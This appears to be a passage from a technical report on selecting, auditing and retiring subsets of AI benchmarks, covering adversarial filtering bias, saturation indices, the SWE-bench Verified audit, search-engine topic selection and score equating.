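*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that the best models scored above 90% by early 2025. The main problem was therefore saturation, but the selection rule probably contributed. It picked tasks on which older models fell short when asked for an answer directly, and such tasks may not be hard for a model that reasons step by step first. Leaks may also have raised scores, since the tasks had been public for years, but their share of the gain is unknown. Some answers were also easy to guess. Seven of the 16 tasks listed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) have only two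 answer options.

BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaced all 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with new ones. Its developers made each new task harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70%. The new set therefore also depends on the models of its time, and it may be disproportionately hard for those two.

### Keeping the questions that a model failed

Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and both fail the same 250. If a developer keeps only the 400 questions that A failed, A scores 0% on the new test and B scores 37.5%, although both scored 60% on the full test. Keeping only the questions that B failed would reverse the scores.

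In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this bias with 18 language models and four datasets. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions. They removed the questions that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated this until few more qualified for removal. They then trained all 18 models separately on each task and scored them on every filtered version.

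Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for almost every model. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives 33%. The ranking also changed with the choice of filtering model, partly by chance, because the scores were now so close that a few answers could move a model several places.

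Nearly every model fell several places out of 18 when tested on questions filtered with its own base model, and none rose. Chance doesn't explain this pattern. The 'filtering' copy and the tested copy had been trained separately, so a later model built on the same base as a filtering model may have the same disadvantage.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in ANLI, a dataset of questions written to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, the model used in the second and third rounds, later scored well below chance on the questions from those rounds, while most other models scored near chance.

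Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and a model solves 80% of the other 950. If the model never happens to match a wrong key, it is marked wrong on all 50 faulty questions and on 190 sound ones. Faulty questions then make up 21% of the filtered set instead of 5%. Phang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In two of their datasets, five people had labeled each question, and filtering with stronger models left questions on which those people agreed less. Some of these questions may have been ambiguous or difficult rather than wrongly labeled.

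### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) filtered questions in a similar way. Each submitted question was run on leading models and rejected if they answered correctly. Reviewers were instructed to double-check that the model's answer was wrong. According to The Decoder, 13,000 questions passed this filter, and 3,000 entered the dataset after experts revised and reviewed them.

Early scores were 3.3% for GPT-4o, 6.2% for Gemini and 9.1% for o1, all of which had been used to filter out questions they answered correctly. Their scores weren't zero, probably because a model's answers can vary between attempts and because reviewers revised some questions. But the filtering lowered these scores, so they can't be compared fairly with those of models that weren't used as filters. A later model that scored 12% would not necessarily be better than o1.

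The bias matters less when comparing two later models, unless one is closely related to a filtering model. The exam also still separates strong models. In data collected by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, the best and fifth-best models were 11.4 points apart.

### Removing the questions that every model gets right

*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) presents a method that removes easy questions from an existing benchmark. After dropping exact duplicates and sections unlike the rest of the benchmark, it applies three filters:

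1. Remove questions that seven leading open models all answer correctly with a confidence above 0.8, but keep a random tenth of them.
2. Remove questions that all seven answer correctly, with the same confidence, when they see only the answer options. This suggests that the question leaked into their training data.
3. Group questions with very similar text, and remove half of each group.

The researchers compared the order of 29 models before and after filtering.

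| Dataset | Questions before | Questions after | Removed | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 69% | 0.95 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 43% | 0.98 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 34% | 0.97 |

Filtering lowered scores, which left more room for improvement. On ARC, the best model dropped from 93.9% to 83.0%, and the gap between the best and worst of 11 models grew from 20 to 31 points. ARC's correlation with human preferences in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, rose from 0.783 to 0.845. The correlation barely changed for the other two datasets.

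Dropping easy questions is safer for later models than dropping hard ones, because a stronger model will probably also solve a question that all seven filtering models solved. It also creates a smaller bias against the filtering models. Suppose the filter removes 35% of a benchmark, and a filtering model and a model not used in filtering both score 80% on the full benchmark. The filtering model solved every removed question. If the other model solved 98% of them, it scores about 1 point higher on the remaining questions (70.3% against 69.2%).

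SMART filtering reduces saturation and removes some leaked questions, but it can increase the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Models rarely agree on a wrong key with high confidence, so the filter keeps most of these questions. If 3% of MMLU's questions had wrong keys and the filter removed none of them, their share would rise to 5.3%. The researchers acknowledge this risk and say their attempt to find such questions automatically didn't work well. They plan to repeat the filtering as models improve, since more questions will become easy. Their main results don't show how well a filtered set works for models released after its selection.

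### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI chose the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by expert review rather than by model results. Three software engineers checked each of 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and the 500 that passed became the new benchmark in August 2024. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons. The first is faulty tasks. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name missing from the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't mentioned in the description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

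The second reason is leaked answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about that parameter from the software's release notes.

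Progress had also slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Faulty tasks, rather than ordinary saturation, may account for much of the slowdown. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks (16.4% of the benchmark). If none could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 83.6%, and the 362 tasks that weren't audited might contain more faults. Near that limit, a model that has memorized a few solutions can outscore a model that is better at programming.

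Neither reason concerns the use of old models to select tasks. The only selection problem was that the human reviewers in 2024 missed many faulty tasks. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered tasks that o3 often failed, and faulty tasks are especially common among those. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also marks the benchmark as flawed.

A subset of the 500 tasks can reproduce these faults even if it represents the full benchmark faithfully. Ayyad and colleagues sorted the tasks by how many past runs had solved them, so some of the "hardest" tasks may have been broken.

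OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and only about 70% were sound, so the best model must have passed some of the broken ones. Faults can therefore raise scores as well as lower them. Some tests may have accepted incomplete solutions, and models may have passed other broken tasks through lucky guesses or leaked information.

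### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation across 60 text benchmarks. They took the scores of the five best models on each benchmark's leaderboard and compared the distance between first and fifth place with its standard error. If the scores are *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub>, their index is

$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

The saturation index equals 1 when all five scores are the same and approaches 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The share was 42.9% for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

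These figures don't show how fast benchmarks saturate, because the study looked at each one only once. The older benchmarks may also be unusually durable, since most of the sample came from reports that may no longer include benchmarks that stopped being useful. Tracking a single benchmark over time gives better evidence about speed, but the speed varies widely between benchmarks. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose 57 points in eight months, while scores on BIG-Bench Hard, which began as a set of tasks that no model did as well as people, took up to three years to pass 90%.

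The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on an unusual choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. On MATH-500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The formula treats it as having about 22 questions, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92. With all 500 questions, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index 0.14. When the actual sizes were used for all the benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although their order changed little.

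This may also explain why Akhtar and colleagues count BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated. It has about 6,500 questions, which the formula treats as about 81. If the top five models scored between 89% and 92%, the index would be 0.65, just below the threshold. An outdated leaderboard with weaker models could also keep the index below the threshold.

The study provides little evidence about the causes of saturation. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence that leaks matter little. The 40 benchmarks with documented problems, such as leaks or wrong labels, were more saturated than the others, but they were also 21 months older on average. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error in the formula.

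LiveBench, a benchmark updated regularly to prevent leaks, had an index of 0.99 even though its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than full saturation because a new kind of model might still outscore the others. New questions can prevent memorization without making a test better at distinguishing between the best models.

### Small topic sets for search engines

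Researchers who test search engines faced the same cost problem long before language models, because people must judge which documents are relevant to each search request, called a topic. Their table of results has systems in place of models and topics in place of questions.

Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson (2009), in *A few good topics*, looked for small topic sets that could replace a full set of 50. They used results from TREC, a long-running series of shared search tests, and removed the weakest quarter of the runs, which left 96. Each run came from one system with particular settings. Results on the best six topics had a correlation of 0.95 with results on all 50. A random set needed 22 topics to do as well, and the worst possible set needed 41.

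There are almost 16 million ways to choose six topics from 50, so some of this success was luck. To measure how much, Guiver and colleagues chose topics using half of the runs and tested them on the other half. The advantage shrank considerably, but the chosen sets still nearly always did better than average sets. The results were similar but noisier on 56 runs from NTCIR, a different series of tests that included searches across languages.

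The test was easier than predicting future systems' results, because all the runs came from the same year and closely related runs could land in both halves. Guiver and colleagues therefore also split the topics, choosing some from one set of 25 and using them to predict the same systems' results on the other 25. This tested the method on new questions but not on new systems. A single well-chosen topic reached a correlation above 0.75, while random selection needed nine topics to do so.

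Guiver and colleagues also found that bad topics were easier to identify than good ones. The same topics kept appearing in the worst sets, while the best sets varied a lot because good topics complemented each other. In one experiment, the best set of nine topics and the best set of ten had none in common. The researchers suggest that excluding bad topics may be more reliable than selecting good ones.

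Roitero, Culpepper and colleagues later found, in *Fewer topics?*, that well-chosen topic subsets missed fewer significant differences between systems than random subsets did. But some subsets gave inaccurate results even when they were quite large, and the researchers concluded that no good method yet guaranteed stable results on new collections.

### Leaving one system out

Search tests depend on old systems in another way. A collection may contain too many documents for people to judge them all, so they judge only a pool of the top results from each participating system. Documents outside the pool usually count as irrelevant, so a later system gets no credit for finding relevant documents that all the earlier ones missed. Humanity's Last Exam has the opposite bias, which puts the filtering models at a disadvantage relative to newcomers.

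Search researchers test for this bias by treating a participating system as if it were new. They remove the judgments for documents that only this system contributed to the pool, score it again, and repeat this for every other system. Suppose eight of a system's top ten documents are relevant, and two of those eight were found by no other system. Removing the judgments for those two lowers its score on the top ten from 80% to 60%. If most systems lose very little, the judgments are probably fair to new systems of a similar kind.

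Developers often submit several versions of one system, which tend to find the same documents. Leaving out only one version would hide the problem, because the other versions would keep those documents in the pool. Researchers therefore often leave out all of a team's systems together, much as Bowyer and colleagues removed whole model families. Even then, the omitted systems come from the same period as the rest, so the test can't show how the judgments would affect the score of a new kind of search engine that finds relevant documents in a new way.

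## How a subset is re-checked and when it should be replaced

Before releasing a subset, benchmark maintainers can test it by treating existing models as if they were new, much as search researchers test their relevance judgments. After release, they can check it against occasional runs on the full benchmark.

### Checks before release

For each check, the maintainers set some models or questions aside, choose the subset and fit the predictor without them, and then compare the estimates with the true scores. Ndzomga repeated the whole task selection for every held-out group of agents. If maintainers instead choose the questions once, using all the models, and hold models out only when fitting the predictor, the held-out models have already influenced the choice, so the measured error is too low. Even a proper check measures the selection method and not the released subset, because maintainers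 normally make the final choice with all the models they have.

| Held out | What a failure suggests | What a pass doesn't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random models | The choice fits the source models by luck | Failure on models unlike the pool |
| Strongest models | The predictor can't go above its old range, or the subset lacks hard questions | Failure on a new kind of strong model |
| One developer's family | The method relies on mistakes that relatives share | Relatives under other names stayed in the pool |
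| One scaffold | Which tasks are hard depends on the agent software | Failure on a scaffold of a very different design |
| Newest releases | Models have recently changed | Failure at the next jump in ability |
| One subject | The estimates don't carry over to new material | Failure on subjects that need other skills |

Held-out models need complete results, or the check can wrongly suggest that the subset has lost accuracy. In Smola's replay on MTEB, the newest models had only 44% of the possible scores, compared with 72% in the random splits. Missing scores may therefore explain some of the apparent loss of accuracy on new models.

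The maintainers should also compare the subset with random subsets of the same size and twice the size. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, which used a benchmark of 519 questions, the average error was 2.65 points with 100 questions chosen by difficulty. With random questions, it was 2.94 points for 100 questions, 2.25 for 150 and 1.79 for 200. The chosen subset was therefore more accurate than a random subset of the same size, but less accurate than one twice as large. By interpolation, about 120 random questions would have matched the 100 chosen ones. Saving about 20 questions per run is worthwhile if past results already exist, but it wouldn't justify many new runs of the full benchmark.

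A single random subset may be unusually good or bad, so the comparison needs many. Zheng and Yang, for example, drew 1,000 for each benchmark. If 200 out of 1,000 random subsets ranked held-out models at least as well as the chosen one, the chosen subset would be better than most random ones, but chance could easily explain that.

### Agreement by subject and between close models

*Coresets Before Score Sets* recommends checking the average error within each capability as well as the overall error, because errors in different subjects can cancel out.

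Maintainers should also report separately how often the subset correctly orders models with similar scores. Yauney and colleagues examined this for models whose MMLU-Pro scores were 2 points apart. With 10 questions, no method ordered them correctly more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, several methods did so more than 90% of the time.

A summary of the results can miss these errors, as happened with a benchmark of knowledge about Taiwan. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 2,665 questions about everyday life there and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven open models got wrong. They then left out several models one at a time, selected questions again using the remaining models, and scored the omitted model on those questions. They write that the resulting ranking matches the ranking on all the questions "everywhere", but their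 results show one exception. Nemotron-Super-120B led Gemma-3-27B by 0.8 points on all the questions but trailed it by 0.2 points after selection.

Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used to select the published questions, scored 1.9 points lower than gemma-4-31B on all the questions but tied with it on the published ones. Gemma-4-31B was used in the selection, which probably lowered its score on the published questions. It scored 59.0% on them and 61.3% on the set chosen without it.

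### Auditing a subset in use

One warning sign that can be monitored without extra testing is a sudden rise in pass rates on the selected tasks, which Ndzomga links to large jumps in ability. Akhtar and colleagues advise maintainers to track how well a benchmark separates models instead of how high the scores are. For a single agent under development, *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* recommends recalibrating after a material change to its model, prompts, tools or execution system, or after a lasting shift in the results on individual questions.

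But results on the subset can't reveal a problem with the questions it leaves out, such as the multi-step questions in the earlier example. To detect such a problem, the maintainers need to audit the subset by running a new model on questions drawn at random from the full benchmark.

Suppose the subset predicts a score of 80%, and the model gets 74% of 400 random questions right. The standard error of the audit is

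$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74\times 0.26}{400}}\approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. The gap of 6 points is therefore about 2.7 standard errors. If the model's true score were 80%, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 95% range for the true score is about 70% to 78%, so the prediction is probably between 2 and 10 points too high.

This is strong evidence that the prediction is wrong for this model, but weaker evidence that the subset has become less accurate since its release, because every predictor makes some errors. Suppose this one had an average error of 2 points in the checks before release, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Combining that with the audit's standard error of 2.2 points gives √(2.2² + 2.5²), or 3.3 points, so the gap is only 1.8 standard errors. A predictor that still worked as well as it did at release would produce a gap this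 large about 7% of the time.

Auditing more models can settle the question. If predictions for four models averaged 6 points too high, the standard error of that average would be 1.7 points, and the gap would be 3.6 standard errors. This assumes that the models aren't closely related and that each is tested on its own random sample of questions. The maintainers should decide which models to audit before they see the subset scores. If they audit only models with surprisingly high scores, they will overestimate the problem, because some of those scores are high by luck.

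A smaller audit would often miss the error. The table shows how often an audit would find a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors when the predicted score is 80% and the true score is 74% or 77%.

| Audit questions | Standard error at 74% | Chance of detecting a 6-point error | Chance of detecting a 3-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 points | 28% | 11% |
| 400 | 2.2 points | 78% | 30% |
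| 1,600 | 1.1 points | Over 99% | 81% |

An audit of 100 questions that finds no problem is therefore little reassurance. Audits can be more precise on small benchmarks, where auditing 400 of 500 questions, for example, reduces the standard error to about 1 point. If the predictor gives an expected result for each question, the maintainers can also use the audit answers to calculate a corrected score with the AIPW formula used by Zhang and colleagues.

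### Ndzomga's maintenance schedule

Ndzomga proposes a schedule in four phases for agent leaderboards that use the 30–70% rule:

1. **Initial full runs:** Use all past runs to estimate each task's pass rate. Five to ten agents are enough for a first estimate, and about 15 for a stable one.
2. **Selection:** Keep the tasks that 30% to 70% of runs solved. If fewer than a tenth of the tasks qualify, widen the band to 25–75%, and then to 15–85%.
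3. **Routine subset runs:** Run new agents on the selected tasks only, and publish rankings. If users need scores, publish the regression's estimates with confidence intervals.
4. **Maintenance:** Keep the tasks fixed, and refit the regression after every five to ten agents if it is in use. Run the full benchmark occasionally, and select new tasks only if Spearman's rho between the subset and the full benchmark falls below 0.75.

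Ten initial runs leave many tasks in the wrong group. If each run attempts a task once, a task that half of all agents solve has an 11% chance of falling outside the band, and one that only 15% solve has an 18% chance of falling inside it. The refits also require more full runs than the schedule seems to imply, because an agent run only on the subset has no full-benchmark score to fit.

The threshold of 0.75 is too lenient for anyone who wants to find the best model. Suppose maintainers run ten models on the full benchmark, and the best one comes only sixth on the subset. The models that truly rank second to sixth each move up one place, and the other four stay where they are. With *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* as the number of models, rho is

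$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\,(5^2+5\times 1^2)}{10\times 99}\approx 0.82$$

The schedule wouldn't require new tasks, even though the subset ranked the best model in the middle of the table. Even reversing the order of the top five would leave rho at 0.76.

The threshold also allows larger ranking errors when more models are compared. With five models, rho falls to 0.70 if the subset ranks the best one third and keeps the others in order, and the maintainers would select new tasks. With 30 models, the subset could rank the best one last and rho would still be 0.81. Ndzomga's rule had an average rho above 0.9 on all the benchmarks that suited it, so a drop to 0.80 would be a serious deterioration. Maintainers could add a second condition, such as reselecting whenever the subset ranks the best model below second place or reverses the order of two models that are more than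 3 points apart.

Public examples of benchmarks that followed a complete schedule in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *Benchmark Health Index*, a 2026 framework for assessing benchmarks, notes that the field lacks a unified way to monitor them as models improve. The closest example is *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, whose team gave developers fixed subsets of 100 to 400 questions. The paper recommends periodic full runs to measure the subsets' error but reports no results from such runs after deployment.

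The team tested how much run history a new selection needs. With 200 questions, a subset chosen from 14 runs on a single day had an average error of 1.41 points, compared with 1.40 for one chosen from 287 runs over four weeks. The unchanged subset also worked for five other families of agents, with an error of 1.47 points compared with 1.86 for random questions. Reselection for a mature agent can therefore require only a few runs, but a test this short doesn't show how soon it becomes necessary.

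Huang and colleagues fixed the selection of questions for OpenTWBench on August 24, 2026, when the seven models used to choose them scored between 46.9% and 74.6%. By October 14, less than two months later, 22 of the 108 models on the leaderboard had scored above that range, and the best had reached 91.6%. The questions still separated the models well, so the outdated range alone was no reason to replace them. Huang and colleagues published each question's difficulty so that anyone could reselect the questions using newer models, but they had not yet done so themselves.

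### Responding to a failed check

The response that takes the least work is to refit the predictor. This works when the subset still contains the necessary information but the formula uses it wrongly. In the earlier example with recall and multi-step questions, many pairs of weights fitted the old models' results equally well. Running the two new models on the full benchmark would fix the weights at 0.6 and 0.4, because only that pair gives both models' true scores. But refitting can't help if the subset has no multi-step questions, or if all the new models get every question in it right.

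In those cases, the maintainers can add harder questions on which recent models differ, or random questions from a subject that the subset doesn't cover. The original questions stay, so results on them remain comparable with older results. But each run costs more, and the maintainers keep paying for questions that no longer distinguish models. They also need a new formula for the overall score, because adding only hard questions lowers the plain average.

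If most of the questions have become uninformative, choosing a new subset makes more sense. This requires complete results from recent models, and the maintainers have to repeat the checks before release with models that were not used to choose the new subset. If too few recent models have complete results, a random subset is safer than a carefully selected one.

None of these responses helps if the best models are indistinguishable even on the full benchmark, or if many of its tasks are broken. The maintainers may then have to retire the whole benchmark. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) recommends regular assessments and distinguishes partial from full retirement. A few labeling errors may justify withdrawing or correcting only the affected questions, while a benchmark built around tasks that no longer matter usually calls for full retirement. It also recommends letting developers appeal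 a decision to retire their benchmark.

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators to write rules for revision, expansion and retirement at the design stage. Otherwise, someone who dislikes a new model's score could use a failed check as an excuse to change the test. They add that saturation can be good news if it means models have mastered the task. Such a benchmark can still detect whether a later version of a model has lost the ability, even though it can no longer distinguish among the best models.

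### Keeping scores comparable

A score of 70% on a new subset may reflect more or less ability than 70% on the old one. Schools face the same problem when they give a different version of an exam each year, and they solve it with a technique called equating. In one common design, the two versions share some questions. AP examinations use this design, according to CASMA (2026), a research center on educational measurement. According to the *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software, shared questions are necessary when the two groups of test takers differ in ability. Without them, nobody can tell whether scores rose because the second group was better or because its version was easier.

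Suppose an old subset and a new one share 30 questions, and the averages are as follows:

| Questions | Last year's models | This year's models | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year's own subset | 62% | 70% | 8 points |
| The 30 shared questions | 60% | 75% | 15 points |

This year's models score 15 points higher than earlier models when both answer the same questions, but only 8 points higher when each group is scored on its own subset. The new subset is therefore about 7 points harder, so an average of 70% on it corresponds to about 77% on the old one.

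The calculation assumes that the shared questions are still as difficult as they were. If five of them had leaked, this year's models might get all five right and only 70% of the other 25. Their average on the shared questions would still be 75%, but their real gain would be about 10 points, and the new subset would be only about 2 points harder. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) reduces the risk of a bad link by dropping shared questions whose estimated values are unstable and giving more weight to those with more answers. The method requires only that the remaining questions keep their difficulty as a group.

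No single equating formula is best. Cambridge Assessment's *The biggest equating study in the world ever* compared 69 techniques using data from 1,000 real exams because experts hadn't agreed on which worked best under which conditions. All these techniques are meant for test versions that cover the same material and differ only slightly in difficulty, so they can't make a mathematics subset interchangeable with a law subset.

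Maintainers of an AI benchmark can also run old models on both versions. Schools can rarely do the same with students, who may learn from the first version, whereas a model with fixed weights doesn't. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends running old models on both versions whenever continuity matters, using the same tasks where possible, and otherwise treating the two sets of scores as separate.

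Testing only a handful of models on both versions of a benchmark gives a rough estimate of how their scores relate. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, revised its test of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it can complete half of the time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the old and new versions using seven models with results on both. A doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with a 95% range of 2.0-fold to 2.6-fold. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in the slope of this relationship would take about 31 models tested on both versions. These models should come from several families and cover the whole range of earlier scores.

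Old models may also be unavailable, because commercial providers withdraw them or update them without changing the name. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) reviews evidence that behavior shifts between dated versions. Open models are safer for re-checking because the maintainers can keep a copy.

*JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, compares new models with a fixed set of 20 and uses version numbers to show which scores are comparable. A change from 1.0 to 1.0.1 may correct data but keeps the same 20 models, so scores remain comparable. A change to 1.1 may replace some of the 20 models while keeping the scale roughly the same. Scores from version 2.0 would not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

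Without such planning, researchers have to look for links afterwards. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that overall ability estimates from the first and second versions of the Hugging Face leaderboard aren't comparable, but suggests that the two versions' partly shared BIG-Bench questions could link them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) instead used models with results from several periods to put successive versions of an index on one scale. GPT-4o from May 2024 was especially useful because it had results on 17 measures between 2024 and 2026.

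### What operators need to publish

Researchers outside the organization that runs a benchmark can't repeat these checks from total scores alone. Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to publish one file with a row for each attempt by an agent at a task, listing the agent, task, result, scaffold, model and submission date. Researchers need the model and scaffold to hold out model families and scaffolds, and the date to replay releases in order. They also need the benchmark version, which is a required field in the format that *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes.

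A model's score also depends on the settings and marking rules. When Huang and colleagues changed how their software extracted answers, one model's score on the same civics questions rose from 20.8% to 93.9%. Without a record of that change, someone re-checking a subset could conclude that the questions had become much easier. *Evaluation Cards: A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of the results in its collection leave out at least one detail of the setup, most often the output length or the settings for generating text.

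*Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format for such data, and IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes tools that convert results from three widely used testing programs. Operators may leave fields blank and omit per-question results, which makes it easier to contribute, but a file can follow the format and still be useless for re-checking a subset.

Whoever releases a subset should also publish its question numbers and weights, the predictor, the source models and the selection date. Without these details, others can't tell whether a model they want to use for a check already influenced the selection. Operators who keep their questions private to prevent leaks can still publish results by question number, which would let outsiders test whether a subset predicts the full score without seeing the questions.
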